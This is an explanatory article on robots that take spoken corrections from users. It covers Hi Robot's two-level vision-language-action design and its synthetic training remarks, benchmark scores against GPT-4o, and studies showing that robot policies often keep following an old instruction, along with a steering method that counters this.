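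Chen and colleagues generated the labels automatically for Bridge, a public collection of recordings from a small robot arm. Several vision models found the objects, tracked them through each video and located the gripper. Google's Gemini 2.0 then split each recording into subtasks and described each subtask in all the styles. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command replaced the original label.

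However, the new labels don't add new movements. If nobody in the Bridge recordings shook a bag to free a trapped object, relabelling won't teach the robot to do it. Shi and colleagues fill such gaps by watching for failures and recording the missing corrections.

Chen and colleagues then ran their own human-commander baseline. A person watched the robot and could interrupt it with a new command, clicking on the camera image to fill in any coordinates. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't steer the arm continuously. With every kind of command available, the robot succeeded at nearly 100% of the tasks.

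The researchers repeated the test with the person limited to one kind of command at a time. Every kind worked better than giving the robot only the original task label, but none was best in every case. Points and traces, which were tested together, worked best with unfamiliar objects. Movement phrases worked best when the task depended on spatial relations, and were the best single kind overall. Task and subtask commands never came first, though they were reliable for familiar steps such as reaching for a known object.

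Movement phrases probably work well because the policy doesn't follow them literally. When told to "move left", the arm tends to move left towards an object instead of drifting left indefinitely. This helps a person who wants the object on the left, but it may frustrate someone who wants the gripper two centimetres further left, where there is no object.

The near-100% result can't be compared directly with YAY Robot's 25–50% for three items, because the tasks are very different. Chen and colleagues' robot used one arm to do things like put food on a plate, which is much easier than squeezing a tape holder into a bag with two millimetres to spare. A comparison within their study is better evidence that a wider vocabulary helps, because the same policy did better when the person could choose among all the kinds of command.

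The wider vocabulary also helped when a model gave the commands. Chen and colleagues trained a VLM to reason briefly about the scene and then write a command. Together with a Steerable Policy, it outperformed standard versions of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, and three earlier methods that train VLAs on reasoning about the scene. They also tried Gemini 3.0 without any robot training, giving it the images and commands from earlier in the task. It made more progress on multi-step tasks than it did when limited to subtask commands. GPT-4V's failure in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what newer VLMs can do in this role, although the study didn't test Gemini on packing a ziploc bag.

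One example closely resembles a user's correction. The robot was supposed to put a hammer on a towel but kept reaching for a toy vegetable. A model limited to subtasks could detect the mistake, but it could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. When Gemini could use movement phrases, it generated "move right and up to the hammer handle", which directed the arm away from the toy vegetable.

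A person watching a robot arm could say that sentence aloud, but not pixel coordinates. In the human test, people clicked on a screen, and the robot resumed only after they had filled in the coordinates. Spoken correction could use points and traces only if a model turned "no, the other one" into a position in the image. Chen and colleagues' VLMs can output such positions, but they worked only from the task and the images, with no user remarks.

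## Letting a vision-language model interpret the remark: Hi Robot

YAY Robot has no way to interpret "that's not trash", because the right movement depends on what the gripper is doing. If it is holding a bowl, the robot should put the bowl down, but if it is empty and reaching for a plate, the robot should leave the plate where it is. So nobody can demonstrate "that's not trash" the way operators demonstrated "move a bit to the left".

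Low-level policies struggle with much smaller departures from their training labels. *RoboThink* (2026) tested one such policy on reworded requests, such as "The stove needs to be on now" in place of "turn on the stove", and the rewording made it fail in about half of its episodes.

An unfamiliar remark does not make the arm pause either. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained models in simulation with empty, nonsensical and impossible instructions. With an empty instruction, all six started moving in every episode, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of them.

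### From "that's not trash" to "open gripper"

Hi Robot's high-level policy is a VLM that turns the remark into a command the low-level policy knows. In slightly simplified notation, Shi and colleagues define the two policies as

p_hi(c_t | I_t, ℓ_t)

p_lo(A_t | I_t, c_t, q_t)

Here I_t stands for the images from all the cameras at time t, ℓ_t for the user's words, c_t for the atomic command, q_t for the positions of the joints and gripper, and A_t for the action chunk. Each p is the probability of what is left of the bar, given what is right of it. ℓ_t appears only in the high-level policy, so the user's words can affect the arm only by changing c_t.

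Hi Robot's high-level policy, unlike YAY Robot's, receives the user's words, so a request can influence every later command. If the low-level policy was trained on the request, such as "pick up the cup", the robot could skip the high-level policy and set c_t equal to ℓ_t.

Shi and colleagues show the commands from the run with the bowl. The user began with "can you clean up only the trash, but not dishes?", and the robot replied "Sure thing!" The high-level policy then issued commands such as "pick up plastic container" and "throw the container away", but it also mistakenly issued "pick up plastic bowl".

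When the user said "that's not trash", a small clip-on microphone picked up the sentence and Whisper transcribed it. The VLM received the text and the current camera images, including one from the robot's wrist. In the published example, it output a reply, "Oh sorry! I'll put it back", and a command, "open gripper". The software sent the reply to a speech synthesiser and passed only "open gripper" to the low-level policy. The next command was "go higher", which moved the gripper away from the bowl.

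Deleting the reply keeps the low-level policy's input close to the short labels in its training data, but it also means that the user and the arm receive different messages. The VLM writes both, and nothing in the design checks that they agree. "I'll put it back" suggests that the bowl will return to its old place, while "open gripper" releases it wherever it is. That works when the bowl is just above the table, but if the arm had already reached the bin, the same command would drop the bowl in.

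Sometimes the VLM outputs only a reply, with no command. In another published example, only dishes remained on the table, and the VLM produced "Done! All trash has been cleared". Removing that reply leaves the low-level policy with no instruction. VLAs tend to move even when their instruction is empty, so either the surrounding software has to hold the arm still or the VLM has to issue a harmless command. Hi Robot's vocabulary includes some, such as "return home".

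Both policies start from PaliGemma-3B, a fairly small VLM with three billion parameters, and the whole system runs on one or two consumer graphics cards. A much larger model might interpret remarks better but would be harder to run every second.

### Inventing remarks for the training data

To learn this translation, the high-level policy needs examples of people interrupting robots. The recordings don't contain any, because the operator only performs the task. Shi and colleagues therefore used another VLM to invent the remarks.

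Hi Robot started with teleoperated recordings of whole tasks, each with a broad label such as "make a sandwich". It split these into skills of one to three seconds, each with its own label. Simple rules also picked out small movements from the raw arm data and gave them labels like "move the right arm to the left".

The generator VLM then worked backwards from each skill. It received the images from that moment and the skill label, and had to invent something a user might have said to make the robot do this. It also wrote a suitable spoken reply. In symbols, the generator is

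p_gen(ℓ_t, u_t | I_t, c_0, …, c_t−1, c_t, P)

where u_t is the reply, c_0 to c_t−1 are the labels of the earlier skills in the recording, and P is a written prompt that describes the task and the kind of exchange to invent.

In one published example from the grocery task, the operator had picked up a KitKat, and the label was "pick up KitKat". From the images and that label, the generator invented the request "can you get me something sweet?" and the reply "sure, I can grab you a KitKat!" The high-level policy is trained in the opposite direction, to output the reply and "pick up KitKat" when given the images and the request. Nobody had to tell the robot that a KitKat is sweet, because the generator had already learned that from web data.

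The earlier labels keep the invented remarks consistent with the state of the task. If the robot has already put lettuce and tomato on the bread, the generator can write a request from the user for another ingredient. Given only the final image, it might invent a request for something already in the sandwich.

To get a varied set of remarks, Shi and colleagues also specified scenario types in the prompt:

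- **Negative task.** The user says what the robot shouldn't do.
- **Situated correction.** The user adjusts an earlier command as the task develops.
- **Specific constraint.** The user states a condition such as a dietary restriction. For "I'm lactose intolerant", the generator might write the reply "Sure, I won't put cheese on it."

The replies had types too, including confirmations, clarifications and error handling.

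An example for "that's not trash" could come from any moment when an operator let go of a dish above the table. The generator only has to supply a reason for letting go, so the operator doesn't need to have made a mistake. Shi and colleagues say they used no deliberate disturbances or corrections. A constraint is just as easy to construct, because every recording of a sandwich made without pickles shows what a robot should do for someone who can't eat them.

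This means that adding a new kind of remark takes much less work than it did for YAY Robot, where somebody had to say each correction while driving the arms. But like relabelling the Bridge recordings, it can't add movements that nobody recorded.

Working backwards from the operator's actions to the user's remarks probably also makes the robot too obedient. Each remark is invented to explain what the operator did next, so in most examples the robot should do what the user asks. Few examples show it disputing a false claim, such as "that's not trash" said about a greasy paper plate. The error-handling replies may cover some of these cases.

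Shi and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Getting useful examples from the generator took some prompt engineering. Each policy also learns about the other's abilities only through the training examples, so the high-level policy can keep issuing a command that the arm usually fails to carry out.

### When an interjection ends

Once the robot has let go of the object, it has complied with "leave it alone." In Hi Robot, the user can then signal that the robot may return to its previous command and continue the task. This is safe because the robot doesn't have to guess whether the person has finished. But the user has to keep paying attention, and if they walk off without giving the signal, the table may be left half-cleared.

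A robot could instead check for itself whether it has done what the user asked. *Green-VLA* (2026) describes a robot whose low-level policy estimates the probability that the current step is over. When the estimate passes a high threshold, such as 0.98, a VLM looks at the scene and decides whether to move on or try again. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) compared ways of deciding when the high-level policy should issue its next command. A success detector of this kind worked consistently well, and asking the VLM to predict how long a command would take worked worst. But their detector in simulation had access to the simulator's own data, and they tested it on ordinary steps. Checking that such a step is done, for example that a bowl is on the table, is easier than checking that the user has nothing more to say about it.

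Many remarks don't need to interrupt the robot's task. *CIRRA* (2026) includes household requests that reach a robot while it is busy, each labelled with the right way to handle it. Of the 20 requests about waste, only two call for the robot to stop its current task. One of them is "The delivery person is waiting at the gate - go now!" Eight others, such as "Grab me an apple on your way too", can wait in a queue, and for the remaining ten the robot should ask a question first. Hi Robot computes a new command after every remark, urgent or not. If the remark can wait, the VLM has to recognise this and repeat the command the arm is already following.

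A constraint such as "I'm allergic to pickles" is harder to handle because the high-level policy may run dozens of times before the sandwich is finished. The policy's formula includes the current images and ℓ_t, but no earlier images, commands or replies, so the policy can account for the allergy only while it remains in ℓ_t.

Shi and colleagues describe ℓ_t as the overall prompt with the user's interactions as context, which suggests that new remarks are added to the old ones. If a new remark replaced the old text, "can you add a bit of lettuce?" would erase the allergy along with the original order. In one published run, a user made that request while the robot was making a cheese and roast beef sandwich, and the robot added the lettuce and closed the sandwich. The run doesn't show whether the original order was still in ℓ_t, because the cheese and beef were already on the bread, where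 the cameras could see them.

Keeping every remark causes a different problem, because old remarks can become ambiguous. If "leave it alone" referred to a chopstick and is still in ℓ_t ten seconds later, "it" could just as well mean the foil tray now in the gripper. The user's signal to resume presumably cancels the remark, which is the right outcome for "leave it alone".

Letting the remark expire is only half right for "that's not trash". The robot should let go of the bowl once it is on the table and get on with its work, but it should also retain the fact that the bowl is a dish. The high-level policy has already misclassified the bowl from the images once. With the bowl back on the table, the images look much as they did before the mistake, so without the remark the robot could easily pick it up again. In the published run, the robot picked up a bag of chips next. Hi Robot has no separate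 place to store a fact once the command that came with it has expired.

Some later systems give the high-level policy more to remember. *τ0-VLA* (2026) includes an explicit memory of the task so far among the high-level policy's inputs. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robix*, trained a VLM at ByteDance that writes a short piece of reasoning before each command, using the history of the exchange:

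P(t_n, a_n, r_n | history, o_n, u_n)

At step n, t_n is the reasoning, a_n the command, r_n the optional reply, o_n the camera images and u_n anything the user has just said. The history keeps all the earlier reasoning and commands as text, but only the most recent images, because images take up a lot of space. If the model generated "the user can't eat pickles" in its reasoning five minutes ago, that sentence is still in the history.

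Hu and colleagues found that success hardly changed whether they gave the high-level policy the last step, the last three, the last five or the whole episode. Summaries of the current episode made no difference or did slight harm. But their tasks took place on tabletops where the cameras could see everything that mattered, and no user interrupted. Memory may matter more when users speak during a task, because an image can show which pieces of fruit are already on their plates but not that somebody mentioned an allergy.

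### How often the robot did what people wanted

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on three tasks. A single arm cleared tables, a pair of arms made sandwiches from up to six ingredients, and a pair of arms on a wheeled base collected groceries from a shelf. The requests included "bus all the yellowish things" and "can you get me something sweet?", and users interrupted with remarks such as "leave the rest" and "that's all, no more".

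Each method had 20 trials per task. The person scoring them didn't know which method was running and recorded two measures:

- **Instruction accuracy** is the proportion of the high-level policy's commands that fit both the user's request and the current scene.
- **Task progress** is the proportion of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement.

One comparison used π0 alone, with the user's words going straight to it. Another replaced Hi Robot's high-level policy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and kept the same low-level policy. GPT-4o had no training on the robot's data, but its prompt listed the most common skill labels and told it to choose among them. Physical Intelligence published the scores:

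| Task and measure | π0 alone | GPT-4o | Hi Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table clearing, instruction accuracy | 36% | 35% | 74% |
| Table clearing, task progress | 61% | 63% | 77% |
| Sandwich making, instruction accuracy | 34% | 13% | 83% |
| Sandwich making, task progress | 42% | 56% | 80% |
| Grocery shopping, instruction accuracy | 39% | 41% | 72% |
| Grocery shopping, task progress | 28% | 72% | 85% |
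| Average, instruction accuracy | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Average, task progress | 44% | 64% | 81% |

Physical Intelligence describes Hi Robot's instruction accuracy as 40% higher than GPT-4o's. That figure is in percentage points, and the actual average gap is slightly larger, at 46 points. Hi Robot's accuracy was about two and a half times GPT-4o's.

The gap in task progress is much smaller, at 17 points. With GPT-4o giving the commands, only 13% of them were right in sandwich making, yet 56% of the ingredients ended up where they belonged. This is probably partly because π0 tends by default to put nearly every ingredient into a sandwich, including some the user wanted. Likewise, a robot that clears everything off a table gets full marks for the trash even if the user asked it to leave the dishes. Instruction accuracy is therefore a better measure of whether the robot followed what the user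 said.

GPT-4o's errors were often basic. It called everything a "plate" or a "spoon", told the robot to pick up something new when the gripper was already holding an object, and once produced "pick up bermuda triangle" despite having a list of commands to choose from. When a user said "no, not that", GPT-4o answered with "pick up chopstick", while Hi Robot said "Sorry!" and opened the gripper.

These scores don't measure how often corrections work. Instruction accuracy averages over all the commands in a trial, most of which are ordinary steps that nobody had commented on. A robot could score 76% whether it mishandled half of the interruptions or handled nearly all of them well. Shi and colleagues give examples of successful corrections but don't report a separate success rate for them.

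The wrong commands, 24% of the total, may also have done less harm than that figure suggests, because the high-level policy runs every second and can replace a bad command before the arm has moved far. Average task progress was only eight percentage points below the 89% that an expert reached by typing the commands.

### Which part of the design did the work

Hi Robot adds a separate high-level policy to π0 and trains that policy on the invented remarks. When Shi and colleagues removed the invented remarks, average instruction accuracy fell by 46 points and average task progress by 39. When they kept the remarks but used them to train a single policy, accuracy fell by 34 points and progress by 19.

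Subtracting those gaps from Hi Robot's averages allows a comparison of all four combinations:

| Design | Instruction accuracy | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 36% | 44% |
| Single policy, with invented remarks | about 42% | about 62% |
| Two policies, without invented remarks | about 30% | about 42% |
| Hi Robot: two policies, with invented remarks | 76% | 81% |

Splitting the robot into two policies was not enough to make it respond to users. Trained without the invented remarks, the high-level policy chose commands that suited the images but ignored the user. It carried on after "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches for people who had ruled them out. This is consistent with the results from YAY Robot, where a high-level policy helped considerably, because that system's task never changed and the policy only had to choose the next step.

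Training on the invented remarks helped a single policy somewhat, mainly in task progress, but it still tended to revert to clearing the whole table. So a VLA with both the images and suitable examples can learn part of the connection between a remark and a movement, but it does much better when it can first restate the remark as a command it already knows.

The accuracy scores for the single policies call for some caution because these policies don't write commands, so the evaluator had to infer the intended action from the arm's movements. The evaluator could presumably also tell that there were no commands, which weakens the blinding. Task progress, which doesn't depend on that judgement, also favours the full system.

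### How far the results reach

Shi and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2025, so it has passed peer review. But the company that built the robot also ran the tests and chose the requests.

Shi and colleagues also invented a separate set of remarks and trained a separate high-level policy for each task. The model that interpreted "that's not trash" had been trained only for clearing tables, and the one that avoided pickles only for making sandwiches. They did this to keep the benchmarks simple, and they expect one policy could cover all the tasks. Until someone tests that, the results show only that a VLM can learn to interpret remarks within a task it was trained for. In a kitchen, the same person might mix tasks by asking for a sandwich, interrupting to have the table cleared and then changing the order.

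The comparison with GPT-4o has a related weakness, because Hi Robot's VLM was trained on the task and GPT-4o was only prompted. The result shows that a small model with the right training can beat a much larger one without it, but general-purpose models may still be able to do the job, especially ones newer than GPT-4o, which is now two years old.

### Newer models in the same role

Fang and colleagues' later test is the closest, because it included interruptions. Its requests also covered constraints and invalid instructions that the robot shouldn't simply obey. The team further trained an open VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, on about 200 billion tokens (word pieces and their image equivalents), including exchanges between people and robots synthesised from task recordings.

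On two sets of requests unlike its training data, the larger Robix model was 3.0 and 11.8 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model. The researchers also compared the models on physical tasks such as clearing tables and packing groceries. When a person drove the arm according to the model's commands, Robix led Gemini by only 1.6 points in task progress. With a VLA moving the arm, it led by 4.3 points. All the other models were at least 28 points behind.

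This study also comes from the developer of the winning system, but it shows a general-purpose model from 2025 nearly matching one trained specifically to direct robots and talk to their users. The gap between Hi Robot and GPT-4o was much larger, so GPT-4o's failures, like GPT-4V's before them, are poor evidence of how newer models would perform.

A larger model isn't necessarily better for this job. Hu and colleagues tried three sizes of Gemini 2.5 as the high-level policy and found little difference between them, as long as each could reason before answering. Results were worse without reasoning, especially in long tasks. They repeated the size comparison with Qwen3-VL and got success rates of 76.0% with 4 billion parameters, 70.7% with 8 billion and 73.3% with 32 billion. Hi Robot's small VLM may therefore not have hurt its performance much.

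Success rose when Hu and colleagues had the VLM mark the objects with boxes, turn those into a written description of the scene, and use the description along with the images. They suggest that VLMs attend less to images as a task gets harder. If so, a VLM would be especially likely to misinterpret a remark like "not that one", since only the image shows what "that" is. But Hu and colleagues didn't test remarks, and they ignored delays.

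A model can be too slow to use even if its decisions are good. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) tested three models in one planning system for a two-armed robot, with 20 runs in each of three scenarios. The times below cover perception, planning, scheduling and checking.

| Model | Complete runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 73.3% | 41.9 s |
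| OpenAI o3 | 80.0% | 91.4 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0% | 34.6 s |

This system plans much further ahead than Hi Robot, so its times aren't typical of a model that only has to write "open gripper". But they show that a robot that runs a complete planning cycle after every remark can respond too late. After 41.9 seconds, the bowl would already be in the bin.

GPT-5.2's result is also a reason not to choose a model by its release date. GPT-5.2 is newer than o3, but its plans often put steps in an illogical order or gave inconsistent details for individual actions. It might do better with another prompt or shorter commands, but a builder still has to test the model in the particular robot.

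### Whether a short command is enough

All these designs depend on a VLM being better at writing commands than at moving the arm. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) supports this. VLMs failed in most episodes when they had to output gripper positions directly. They succeeded far more often when they gave a VLA short goals in words, and more often still when they also marked the target on the image. Using a stronger model with more reasoning didn't make direct control as successful as giving commands. In scenes unfamiliar to the VLA, however, the strongest model did better by writing code that called 3D perception tools.

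Rewording an instruction can be enough to get a robot moving again. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a VLM that monitors a robot and does this when the task stalls. In one case it wrote "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board", which specified the tool for the low-level policy to pick up. Hi Robot handles a user's remark in a similar way, but the VLM in *Body and Soul* has to detect the problem itself. *RoboThink* similarly reports that rewriting the instruction raised one policy's success rate from 76% to 90% without further training.

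Language alone still leaves out a lot of information. *InteractVLA* (2026) compared two agents that directed a VLA. One could only send it language, while the other had a richer connection that included feedback based on the robot's actions. Over 30 trials per task on a real robot, the average score with the richer connection was 92.5 for tidying a tabletop, up from 65.5 with language alone, and 74.6 for standing a bottle upright, up from 37.9. The tests didn't involve interruptions, but the richer connection gave the agent some information about how the low-level policy was performing, which Shi and colleagues say Hi Robot lacks.

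The missing information matters most when a remark concerns distance or timing. To interpret "That's not trash," the VLM has to identify an object and use information about what bowls are for, the kind of information it learns from web data. For "You have to get lower, otherwise you'll keep missing," it has to estimate how much lower. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) gave a VLM the same video of a failed attempt that a person had seen and asked it to supply the correction, including its size and timing. The person's corrections rescued some of the failed attempts, but none of the VLM's did.

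## When the robot keeps following the old instruction

A high-level policy can turn "no, the blue one" into "pick up the blue block" while the gripper is still on its way to the red block. The command is correct and arrives in time, but the arm may continue to the red block because the low-level policy outputs much the same movements after receiving the new command as it did before.

YAY Robot and Hi Robot both depend on instruction switching, which means replacing one command with another while the arm is moving. If the low-level policy doesn't respond to the new command, a better microphone or a more capable VLM won't help.

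### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Researchers usually test a VLA by giving it one instruction at the start of an episode and checking at the end whether it completed the task. LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark, works this way. Its ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on a stove, all take place in the same scene, so at the start the policy needs the instruction to choose among them. Once the gripper is just above the bowl, the image alone makes a bowl task likely. A test that never changes the instruction can't show whether the instruction still affects the robot's actions at that point.

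*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs that each succeeded at over 90% of LIBERO-Goal tasks. Each model began one task and then received the instruction for another at various points, with ten runs for each combination. The average success rate after a switch was 40.3% for π0.5 (the successor to Hi Robot's low-level policy), 29.5% for MolmoAct and 25.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

### Later switches fail more often

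*DERAIL* (2026) measures how the success rate depends on when the instruction changes. It tests three VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) and two world-action models (Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA), which also learn to predict how the scene will change. In its first benchmark, LIBERO-Goal-Switch, the robot works on one task for a set number of steps and then receives the instruction for another. The researchers tried all 90 ordered pairs of the ten tasks at each switching step.

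When the instruction changed, they discarded the rest of the current action chunk and cleared any stored context, so movements left over from the old instruction can't explain the failures.

| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
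| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

These switches come very early for a spoken correction. At 20 steps per second, the rate of the study's videos, step 25 is 1.25 seconds into the movement. YAY Robot's recordings allow two seconds for a person to react, and someone who takes that long can't start speaking before step 40. π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time when it received the new instruction at step 40, and 17.8% of the time at step 60.

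Some late switches are probably harder in any case, because the robot may already be holding an object or have knocked it over. The second benchmark, run in the CALVIN simulator with three coloured blocks and a button on a table, mostly removes that difficulty. The researchers placed the arm partway along a saved path to one object, before it had picked anything up, and gave it the instruction for a different object. They grouped the starting positions into early, middle and late, with 240 episodes in each group. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of the early episodes, 5.8% of the middle and 0.8% of the late.

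The policy in this benchmark never received the old instruction. It started near the red block, and its only instruction was "lift the blue block". The failures therefore can't come from a memory of the earlier command, and must have to do with the arm's position and what the cameras showed.

The researchers call this failure trajectory hijacking, which includes both completing the wrong task and drifting partway towards it. In a version of the CALVIN test with live instruction switches, π0.5 completed a wrong task in only 14.6% of its failures, and Fast-WAM in 1.3%. The demonstrations for each task never started next to another task's object, so some of the remaining failures may have happened because the position was unfamiliar, rather than because the robot was drawn towards the old object.

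A real arm had similar trouble. It began reaching for a red or blue block, and after 20 or 30 steps the instruction changed to the other colour. With π0 controlling it, the arm picked up the newly requested block in 22 of 80 trials. In one failure, it moved only part of the way across and closed its gripper on nothing.

### "Remain still"

To see how much the words matter, *DERAIL* replaced every instruction in four LIBERO task sets with "remain still" from the start. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 60.3% of episodes, and π0.5 in 55.6%. When the researchers kept the instructions and replaced the camera images with a plain colour, no policy succeeded more than 1.9% of the time.

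When the instruction was "remain still", OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.2% of the tasks in the LIBERO-Object set, where each scene goes with one task, but only 9.2% in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. The instruction clearly affects what the model does when the opening image fits more than one task.

None of these policies had learned what "remain still" meant, so the researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on that instruction. They added 100 short recordings of the arm holding still at positions all over the workspace, each paired with the instruction "remain still". Then they let the policy begin each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps.

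In all 50 runs, the gripper ended up more than 10 cm from where it had been at the switch. Its average distance from that point was 7 cm after 20 steps, the length of the training recordings, and 23 cm after 100 steps. A hundred recordings is a small amount of training, so more examples might work better, and the researchers tested only this one policy. But a policy that has learned the phrase can evidently still fail to act on it mid-task. VITA-E's stops didn't depend on this ability, because its software ended the movement loop.

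In a related test, the researchers let OpenVLA-OFT work on one of three tasks for 25 steps, moved the gripper by up to 3 cm, and changed the instruction to "remain still". The policy still finished the original task in 88–100% of trials. It could correct for the displacement, so it was responding to the current images but not to the instruction to stop.

### Why the image outweighs the words

The likely cause is the training data. Each demonstration has a single instruction from beginning to end. When the gripper is a few centimetres above the bowl, the operator almost always goes on to grasp the bowl, and few or no recordings show the gripper there while the instruction is "turn on the stove". The policy can therefore predict the operator's next movement from the image alone, so training does little to make it use the instruction at that point.

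Chen, Tian and colleagues express this with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

Here s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, A is the movement, L is the instruction, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible movements are. The first term measures how much the policy's possible movements vary in that state across all the instructions. The second measures how much they still vary once the instruction is known. The difference is large if ten instructions produce ten different movements, and zero if they all produce the same movement, in which case changing the instruction can't redirect the arm.

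The correlation between this quantity and success after a switch was 0.74 across several models and above 0.9 among versions of π0.5. An engineer can calculate it without running whole episodes, and so can use it to find the states in which a robot won't respond. A high value doesn't guarantee that the robot responds correctly, since different instructions could lead to different but equally wrong movements.

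*DERAIL* also found that the sight of the gripper near a bowl was almost enough on its own to make OpenVLA-OFT grasp it. The researchers changed the instruction to "remain still" when the model was partway through reaching for the bowl. With normal images, it went on to lift the bowl in all 20 trials. When they masked out everything except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17.

With the camera images frozen at the starting view, so that the arm no longer appeared to approach the bowl, the policy never lifted the bowl. This is weaker evidence, because frozen images also conflict with the measured joint positions, and that mismatch could disrupt almost any behaviour.

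### The new instruction gets lost on the way to the arm

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the name of the new object reaches a policy's internal layers even when the policy fails to follow the instruction. They took scenes that the policies associated with one target and, from the start of the episode, asked for another object that was visible and within reach.

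| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The instruction never changed during these episodes, but they show that the same kind of failure can occur before the arm has moved, if training has associated the whole scene with one object.

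The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the requested object from the internal representations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were right almost every time. But the instruction contributed fairly little to the movements these policies generated, as estimated from their attention layers. On the real robots, its share was 9.7% for π0.5 and 13.5% for GR00T, and the rest came from the images and the robot's own state.

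In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked up the tomato sauce both times. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that attention causes the failure. Even a small share of attention could determine the action if it occurred at the right point in the network.

*DERAIL* locates the loss more precisely in π0.5, whose language backbone processes images and text and whose action expert generates the movements. The researchers compared how four instructions affected each part at two moments as the robot moved toward a wine bottle. Near the bottle, the differences between these effects were still 95% of their earlier size in the language backbone, but only 16% to 19% in the action expert. The detailed comparison covers one trajectory, and a second showed the same pattern.

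OpenVLA-OFT's attention also became less responsive to the instruction during a task. Changing the instruction after 24 steps shifted where the model attended in the image about half as much as the same change did at the start, in both camera views and for all 12 pairs of tasks tested.

So the policy can encode the requested object almost perfectly while the arm goes somewhere else. A high-level policy that only rephrases "pick up the blue block" may not solve this, since the name has already reached the network. Commanding an intermediate movement might work better, as it did when a Steerable Policy kept reaching for a toy vegetable instead of a hammer. A command such as "go higher" could move the gripper away from the old object before the new one is named, though none of these studies tested that.

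### Steering away from the old task

*DERAIL* proposes a remedy called Counterfactual Action Steering (CAS), which needs no further training. After a switch, the software asks the policy for the next movement under the new instruction. It then asks what the movement would have been under the old one, with the same images. Both answers may point towards the old object, but the first usually points there less strongly. CAS takes the difference between them and exaggerates it:

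a_final = a_new + Σ_i w_i (a_new − a_i)

Here a_new is the movement predicted for the new instruction, a_i is the movement predicted for an interfering task i, and w_i sets how strongly to steer away from that task. The interfering task is often the old one, but it can be any task whose usual path runs close to the gripper.

An invented example in one dimension shows how this works. Suppose the new object is in the positive direction and the old object in the negative direction. Under the new instruction, the policy predicts a movement of −2 mm, which still goes the wrong way. Under the old instruction it predicts −6 mm. With a weight of 1, the corrected movement is

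−2 + 1 × (−2 − (−6)) = +2 mm

The arm now moves towards the new object, although neither prediction alone would have moved it that way. With a weight of 0.6, the maximum allowed for any single task in the simulations, the result would be +0.4 mm. With 0.3 it would be −0.8 mm, and the arm would still drift slowly towards the old object. If both instructions produce the same movement, the difference is zero and CAS has no effect.

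CAS chooses the weights by comparing the gripper's position with stored paths from the demonstrations. For each task other than the new one, it calculates d_i, the average distance from the gripper to the 30 nearest points on that task's paths. It ignores tasks whose d_i is above a threshold and gives the others a weight of w_i = λ/d_i, where λ is a fixed setting. CAS therefore steers harder away from a task when the gripper is closer to that task's usual path.

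| Policy | LIBERO, switch at step 25 | With CAS | CALVIN, middle range | With CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 12.2% | 15.6% | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 45.4% |
| π0.5 | 34.4% | 44.4% | 5.8% | 54.6% |
| Fast-WAM | 20.0% | 34.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| LingBot-VA | 58.9% | 65.6% | 9.6% | 25.0% |

On the real arm, CAS raised successful switches from 22 to 52 out of 80. The direction of the correction matters more than its size. In the middle CALVIN range, enlarging π0's predicted movements cut its success rate to below 3%, and reversing the correction cut it to zero. When the researchers kept the corrected direction but shrank the movement to its original size, π0 still succeeded in 42.5% of episodes.

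The gains on LIBERO are much smaller, and more than half of π0.5's switches at step 25 still failed. CAS also relies on the policy's prediction for the new instruction to open and close the gripper. If the robot is already holding the wrong object, CAS has no mechanism to make it put the object down first.

With CAS, π0 took an average of 157 milliseconds to choose the next chunk, up from 102, a negligible increase compared with a person's reaction time. A bigger obstacle is that CAS needs a list of the tasks the robot might default to, with stored demonstration paths for each. These are easy to provide for four or ten tasks, but harder for the open-ended requests that Hi Robot accepts.

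A simpler version steers away only from the old instruction, with a fixed weight, and needs no stored paths. It raised π0's success in the middle CALVIN range from 6.7% to 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for full CAS. The researchers chose the best of five weights using the same test, so 35.4% is a slightly optimistic estimate. This version would suit a voice-controlled robot because the software always has the command the user has just interrupted.

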